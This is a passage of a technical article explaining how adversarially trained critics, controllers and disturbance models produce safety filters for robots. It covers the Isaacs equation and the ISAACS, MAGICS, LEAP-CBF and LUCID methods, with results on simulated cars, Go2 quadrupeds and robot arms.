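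The worst-case value $V(x)$ makes this distinction. It is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. With $f(x,u,d)$ for the state that follows $x$ under control $u$ and disturbance $d$, the value satisfies the Isaacs equation, named after Rufus Isaacs, who developed the theory of such games in the 1950s:

$$V(x) = \max_u\ \min_d\ \min\{\,g(x),\ V(f(x,u,d))\,\}.$$

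The inner minimum is the lower of the present margin and the worst future margin. The disturbance comes after the control in the equation, so it can react to what the controller has just done. A state is safe if $V(x) \ge 0$. In the example, $V$ is 0.5 at the lower speed and −0.67 at the higher one.

For systems with up to about six state variables, a computer can solve the equation on a grid of states. The state of a four-legged robot has 36 variables, so a grid with even ten points per variable would need $10^{36}$ values. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has to approximate the solution instead.

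### The critic's target

The critic $Q(x,u,d)$ estimates the worst-case value after a given control and disturbance. During training, it learns from recorded steps that lead to a next state $x'$ with margin $g'$. The controller and the adversary each choose an action in $x'$, and a slowly updated copy of the critic gives the resulting value $Q'$. The critic then moves towards the target

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,g' + \gamma\,\min\{g', Q'\}.$$

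Suppose $g' = 0.4$, $Q' = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The target is $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.13$. The robot has a comfortable margin now but is heading for a smaller one, which mostly determines the target. If $g'$ were −0.2, the target would be −0.2 for any $Q'$ above −0.2, because a good future cannot cancel a failure that has already happened, as it can in a critic that adds up rewards.

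Without the discount factor $\gamma$, the Isaacs equation has false solutions. For example, if no margin is below −10, a critic that assigned −10 to every state would satisfy the equation. With $\gamma$ below 1, the equation has only one solution.

However, discounting also makes the critic's values too high when failure is far off. Suppose a robot has a margin of 0.4 now and will unavoidably reach a margin of −0.1 in 20 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the exact discounted value is 0.34, so a filter would treat the state as safe. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the value is −0.09. The discount factor therefore has to be close to 1 for the critic to detect failures many steps away.

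### Three networks and a leaderboard

Hsu and colleagues train three networks: the critic, a controller whose only objective is to stay safe, and an adversary that chooses the disturbances. They first train the controller without disturbances and then train the adversary to attack it. Finally, they train both together, the controller to raise the critic's value and the adversary to lower it.

The critic and the adversary learn at every update, but the controller learns only at every $\tau$-th update. Because the controller does not change in between, the adversary can stay close to a best response to it, as in Zhang and colleagues' fix for linear systems.

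The algorithm also keeps a leaderboard of past controllers and adversaries. Periodically, it adds the current pair, plays every controller against every adversary and drops the worst performer on each side. At the start of each episode, it draws an opponent for the controller from the remaining adversaries, favouring those that cause failures most often. This keeps the controller from overfitting to one adversary and gives the critic examples of several kinds of failure.

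### A car with a known solution

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot car half a metre long, driving on a straight road 1.2 metres wide with five obstacles. The state had five variables, two for position and one each for speed, heading and steering angle, and the disturbance could alter the rate of change of each. With so few variables, the researchers could also compute a numerical solution on a grid and compare the learned networks with it. The grid solution had 91 million values, and the networks together had fewer than 70,000 parameters.

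A critic can label a state safe when the worst disturbance can cause a failure from it (a false-safe error), or unsafe when a good controller could avoid failure (a false-unsafe error). On a slice of the state space with speed, heading and steering fixed, the critic's false-unsafe rate was 20.4 per cent, much higher than its false-safe rate of 1.4 per cent.

The learned controller also failed against the numerically computed worst disturbance from 10.4 per cent of the states where the best controller would have stayed safe. Controllers trained without disturbances or under random ones were much less robust, and their safety deteriorated quickly as the disturbances grew.

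The researchers then used the networks in three filters. Each one lets a task controller drive until a check fails, and then the safety controller takes over:

| Check on the proposed action | Trials kept safe |
|---|---|
| Sign of the critic's value | 94% |
| Simulated play against the learned adversary | 99% |
| All disturbances within the bound | 100% |

A gameplay filter tests a proposed action in a simulator, then continues the simulation with the safety controller playing against the learned adversary. It rejects the action if the simulated episode ends in failure. This requires a simulator that runs faster than real time, but not equations of motion.

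The last check also begins by simulating the proposed action and the safety controller's response, but without a disturbance. It then computes a region around the simulated path that contains every path the car could take under disturbances within the bound. The filter allows the action only if the whole region avoids failure for the next 50 steps, or 5 seconds. If a later check fails, the car follows the last plan that passed. Hsu and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe for the checked period, as long as real disturbances stay within the bound.

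Raising the critic's threshold from 0 to 0.05 also kept every trial safe, but the developer has to find such a threshold by experiment, and no proof supports it. Both filters that kept every trial safe intervened more often than the gameplay filter, which came close to the numerical solution in safety and in how often it intervened.

These percentages apply to 395 starting states from which the learned safety controller could survive the worst disturbance and the task controller could not. They measure how well each filter decides when to intervene. In states where the safety controller itself fails, even a timely intervention may not prevent a crash.

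### A weak adversary makes the filter overconfident

Errors by the controller and errors by the adversary have opposite effects on a gameplay filter. Let $\hat u$ be the learned controller, $\hat d$ the learned adversary, and $J(\hat u,\hat d)$ the smallest margin when they play from state $x$. Then

$$\min_d J(\hat u, d) \le V(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_d J(\hat u, d) \le J(\hat u, \hat d).$$

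The left side of both inequalities is the margin that the learned controller can actually guarantee. By the first inequality, a weak controller guarantees a smaller margin than the best controller would, so the filter intervenes in some states that a better controller could have handled. These extra interventions are inconvenient but safe.

When the filter checks safety by simulated play, a weak adversary makes the simulated margin too large. If the worst disturbance would give a margin of −0.1 but the learned adversary only reaches 0.05, the filter allows an action that can end in a crash. In the car test, simulated play wrongly predicted safety in 12 per cent of the states from which the learned controller failed in the true worst case. Hsu and colleagues therefore keep the learned controller in their most careful filter but replace the learned adversary with all possible disturbances.

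Both errors affect the critic, because its targets depend on the actions of both agents. Its own approximation errors can also make its estimates too high or too low. A failure that the adversary never finds is more dangerous when training a safety critic than when retraining a controller, because the retrained controller is merely no better in that situation, while the critic may mark the situation as safe.

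### Making the training converge

*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the unstable training that can leave the adversary weak. It treats training as a game with three players, in which the critic moves first, the controller second and the adversary last. Each player accounts for how those after it will respond, so the critic's gradient includes an estimate of how its update will change the other two networks. The adversary also learns faster than the controller.

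They prove that the three networks converge to a local equilibrium if training starts close enough to it, the adversary learns sufficiently faster than the controller, and the critic's learning rate shrinks sufficiently faster than the controller's. The proof covers networks, unlike Zhang and colleagues' result for linear systems, but it doesn't show how to find a suitable starting point. A local equilibrium may also be a poor one, because there may be a better attack that the adversary can't reach through small changes.

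The exact calculation multiplies the cost of an update by about 10.5 for soft actor-critic, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies it by 1.8. On a pendulum that the controller has to swing up and keep balanced, they played every controller against every adversary. The table gives the controller's win rate:

| Controller | Against MAGICS adversary | Against faster adversary, ordinary critic | Against adversary trained at equal rates |
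|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 66.5% | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Faster adversary, ordinary critic | 51.5% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Equal rates | 61.3% | 60.3% | 80.3% |

Adversaries that learned at the same rate as the controller won fewer than a fifth of games, while those that learned faster won between a third and a half against the same controllers. A developer who relied on an equal-rate adversary would have greatly overestimated how safe these controllers were. Most of the improvement came from the faster learning, since the more elaborate critic update made no consistent difference to the adversary's strength.

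The researchers also tested a real Unitree Go2 while a person pulled it from different directions. Training had included forces of up to 50 newtons. With a filter based on MAGICS, the robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds under pulls that peaked above 120 newtons, but with one based on ISAACS, it failed under weaker pulls. This is encouraging because a human chose the disturbances and they exceeded the training limit. However, a person can't repeat a sequence of pulls exactly, and the researchers don't report how many times they repeated the test.

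### An adversary for every action the filter may consider

An adversary that has converged to an equilibrium can still be unreliable for some of the judgments a safety filter has to make. It has learned the best response to one particular safety controller, but the filter also has to judge actions proposed by a task controller, and these may be very different from the safety controller's. For example, if the safety controller always crouches when something pulls the robot, the adversary learns which pulls topple a crouching robot, but may not learn which ones topple a robot in the middle of a long stride.

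*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, April 2026) proposes training the adversary a second time while keeping the critic fixed. In this second round, the adversary trains against many controllers, saved at different stages of training runs with different random seeds. The adversary sees the proposed action as well as the state, so it can choose a different disturbance for each action.

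Their filter also intervenes more gradually. A control barrier function is a function whose value the controller must not let fall too fast. The filter looks for the action closest to the task controller's proposal that satisfies

$$\min_d Q(x,u,d) \ge \beta(V(x)),$$

where $\beta$ specifies how much of the current value must remain after one step. With $\beta(V) = 0.9V$, for example, a robot whose value is 0.5 may take any action that leaves at least 0.45 in the worst case. As the value approaches zero, the permitted decrease shrinks too. The filter therefore makes small corrections early, whereas a filter that switches between two controllers waits until the last moment and then takes over completely.

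Oh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Go2 robot that had to walk forward while an adversary applied up to 50 newtons to any point on its torso. A trial failed if any monitored corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 100 per cent of the time with the new filter, 38 per cent with a switching filter and 16 per cent with no filter. The switching filter alternated so rapidly between its two controllers that the robot often made no real progress.

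The 100 per cent figure probably overstates the filter's robustness, because the test disturbances came from the same network that the filter used to predict them. A new adversary might find pulls that this network misses. On a simple pendulum, the researchers did compute a new worst-case disturbance against each filter, and every filter kept the pendulum safe in all 20 of its runs. The quadruped comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the retrained adversary from that of gradual intervention. A formal result in the paper covers only disturbances produced by small changes to the trained adversary.

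### Measuring the effort needed to cause a failure

A stronger adversary reduces the safety critic's false-safe predictions, but it can also cause false alarms if its disturbances are unrealistic. In all the methods above, the designer limits the size of a disturbance at each moment but not how long it lasts.

Two methods from the autumn of 2026 limit the adversary in other ways. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, train it to cause a failure with as little total effort as possible. For a fixed fallback controller, the safety value of a state is

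$$J(x) = \min_{d}\int_0^T \ell(d_t)\,dt,$$

where $T$ is the time of failure and $\ell$ is the effort per unit of time, such as the size of the force. The value is zero in the failure set and infinite if no disturbance can cause a failure.

This value reflects how easily an adversary can cause a collision, which distance alone does not capture. A robot walking away from a box may be only a few centimetres from it, but an adversary would have to turn the robot around to make it collide. A robot 2 metres away and running towards the box may need only a small push at the wrong moment. A critic based on distance can wrongly rank the first state as more dangerous if it ignores how much force a collision requires.

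The designer then chooses a budget $D$. With a budget of 2 newton-seconds, the adversary can push with almost 20 newtons for a tenth of a second or almost 1 newton for two seconds. The basic filter lets the task controller act while $J(x)$ exceeds $D$ and switches to the fallback otherwise. If $J(x)$ is exact, no disturbance with a total effort below $D$ can cause a failure. Before any failure, there is a last moment at which $J(x)$ equals $D$. The fallback is in control from then on, and causing a failure from that state takes a total effort of at least $D$.

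This argument gives slightly more than the stated guarantee, because effort before that last moment doesn't count toward $D$. Brief pushes spread over a long day may therefore add up to more than $D$ without causing a failure. It is harder to guarantee safety against a steady wind, since it can use up the budget during one long period under the fallback.

Minimizing effort resembles the search for likely failures in adaptive stress testing, but it needs no probability model. The designer still has to choose how to measure effort. Squared force penalizes large pushes more heavily than absolute force, much as a Gaussian model gives them lower probability than a Laplace model does.

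Training alternates between the two agents. The adversary first looks for the attack that makes the frozen fallback fail with the least effort. The fallback then trains without any disturbance, learning to stay in states where the adversary's critic predicts that causing a failure would take a lot of effort. After the adversary trains one last time, two more networks identify states where the fallback fails by itself and states where the adversary cannot cause a failure. One alternation was enough in all of So and colleagues' experiments.

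In one simulation, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second had to travel 12 metres among five faster agents, some of which an adversary briefly pushed towards it. With filters trained for a fixed maximum disturbance, the robot collided too often when the maximum was small and made too little progress when it was large. LEAP-CBF balanced safety and progress better than these filters did at any maximum tested. It also did best in a test where six agents swapped places and their motors responded with a delay absent from training.

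In a hardware test, a Go2 had to visit four waypoints in 30 seconds while a small drone made random turns towards it. During training, the simulated drone had always flown straight. LEAP-CBF had the best results, followed by a filter trained with the ISAACS approach. The drone's sudden turns are brief, which suits an effort budget, so LEAP-CBF's advantage might be smaller under persistent disturbances.

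The asymmetry between the two agents applies here too. If the adversary misses the easiest attack, the learned value is higher than the true value and the filter intervenes too late. As So and colleagues point out, their guarantees hold for the exact value and do not automatically extend to the learned approximation.

### Disturbances inside a learned world model

Some tasks have no simulator in which an adversary could apply disturbances. A robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate must handle oil, friction and the egg's weight, none of which its cameras measure directly. A world model is a network that learns from recorded images and actions to predict what will happen next. It predicts a latent state, which is a compressed summary of the scene made up of perhaps a thousand numbers with no individual physical meaning.

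In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) let the adversary alter these predictions. The world model predicts a range of possible next states, partly because its observations don't show whether the spatula is oily. The adversary shifts the prediction towards the outcomes worst for the robot, and a safety critic learns from the results, much as in ISAACS.

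Without tight limits, the adversary could produce a false failure by shifting the prediction to a latent state that corresponds to no possible scene. The LUCID method therefore imposes two limits. The altered prediction must stay close to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The resulting state must also resemble the states in the training recordings, as measured by a separate network.

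The researchers set each limit from data, using a method called conformal prediction, instead of relying on the designer's guess about plausible disturbances. They take recordings that they kept out of training, find the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that 99 per cent of these scores stay below. With 1,000 recordings, the threshold is about the tenth-highest of these scores. A new recording from the same source then has about a 99 per cent chance of staying within the limit.

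Seo and Bajcsy checked the method on a simulated car that the world model knew only from images. They could calculate the truly unsafe states, because they had programmed the disturbances themselves. The table shows the critic's errors when the disturbances moved the car sideways or along the road:

| Adversary in training | Safe states labelled unsafe | Unsafe states labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
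| None | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Half the calibrated distance | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Both calibrated limits | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Twice the calibrated distance | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| No check for unfamiliar states | 75.9% | 0.0% |

The critic missed a third of the dangerous states when it was trained without an adversary. Training with an adversary that could invent unfamiliar states made it catch all of them, but it also rejected three quarters of the safe states. The failures this adversary found were artifacts of the world model, and the critic learned to avoid them as if they were real.

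The calibrated limits also have two weaknesses, which Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge. The 99 per cent figure applies to ordinary recordings, but the adversary steers the predictions away from them. The world model also can't represent outcomes it hasn't learned, so the adversary can't find entirely new kinds of failure.

A later test of LUCID used a simulated arm that had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. Masses and friction varied from run to run. With one learned task policy and no filter, the arm completed the task in 44 per cent of 2,000 runs and failed in 54 per cent. A filter trained without an adversary barely changed these rates. LUCID raised completions to 73 per cent and cut failures to 19 per cent. When LUCID ran without its check for unfamiliar states, the arm failed in 43 per cent of runs and never completed the task.

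In the egg task on a real arm, where different kinds of tape on the spatula varied the friction, LUCID's safety filter reduced failures from 44 to 13 per cent. Using the altered predictions without a filter, to choose among eight action sequences proposed by a task policy, also raised success from 35 to 70 per cent (7 to 14 of 20 trials). No adversary controlled the real egg, so the disturbances simulated in the world model must have had something in common with those caused by a real change of surface.

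### False alarms in ordinary conditions

Even an exact worst-case critic can be too cautious for ordinary use. Suppose the car in the earlier example is 2 metres from the wall and travelling at 3.6 metres per second. With normal brakes it can stop 15 centimetres short, but with weakened brakes it would crash. A worst-case filter never lets the car get into this state. If the brakes weaken in one stop out of 10,000, the filter slows the car early 9,999 times for every time it needs to. That may be worthwhile to avoid a crash, but only if the car can still do its job.

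In the ISAACS test, Hsu and colleagues compared the critic with the worst-case solution, not with ordinary driving, so the 20.4 per cent of false-unsafe predictions add to the caution already built into that solution. The errors should matter most near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. A car on an empty road might rarely get near it, while a robot in a crowded kitchen could spend most of its time there. The error rate over a grid of states therefore doesn't predict how often a filter will interrupt useful work.

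Tests with recorded actions give more direct evidence. Seo and Bajcsy took 100 sequences of commands with which a person had successfully completed the block task and replayed each of them under 20 combinations of mass and friction:

| Filter | Completed | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 47% | 20% |
| Trained without an adversary | 31% | 40% | 29% |
| LUCID | 34% | 11% | 55% |
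| No check for unfamiliar states | 5% | 6% | 89% |

LUCID prevented most of the failures, but hardly any of the rescued runs completed the task. This was partly because the filter was cautious and partly because the replayed commands could not adapt after it moved the arm. When the task policy could react, LUCID increased completions considerably. A low failure rate alone can be misleading, since the filter with the fewest failures in this table was the least useful.

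A filter can also obstruct a task because its value includes only safety. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simulated Go2 robot that has to jump across a 25-centimetre gap. With a filter that only avoided failure, the robot did not complete the jump and left its hind legs on the starting side. When the filter also required it to reach the other side, it jumped but failed to land safely.

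The paper's own filter combines two learned values. One measures whether the robot can stay safely on the far side, and the other measures whether it can safely reach a state from which it can stay there. With this filter the robot crouched, jumped and landed safely, both in simulation and on hardware. The task controller, which was the same in every case, only walked towards the far side, so the jump had to come from the filter.

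Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the jerky behaviour of switching filters to task policies that ignore safety and keep trying to cross the boundary. They train a single policy under adversarial disturbances, using a joint value in which the safety value limits how much task reward can count. Like the S2C players, which trained with their filter, this policy gains nothing by pushing against one. It had almost no safety violations in simulated control tasks. But it is still trained against the worst disturbance the budget allows, so an unrealistic budget would make it too cautious as well.
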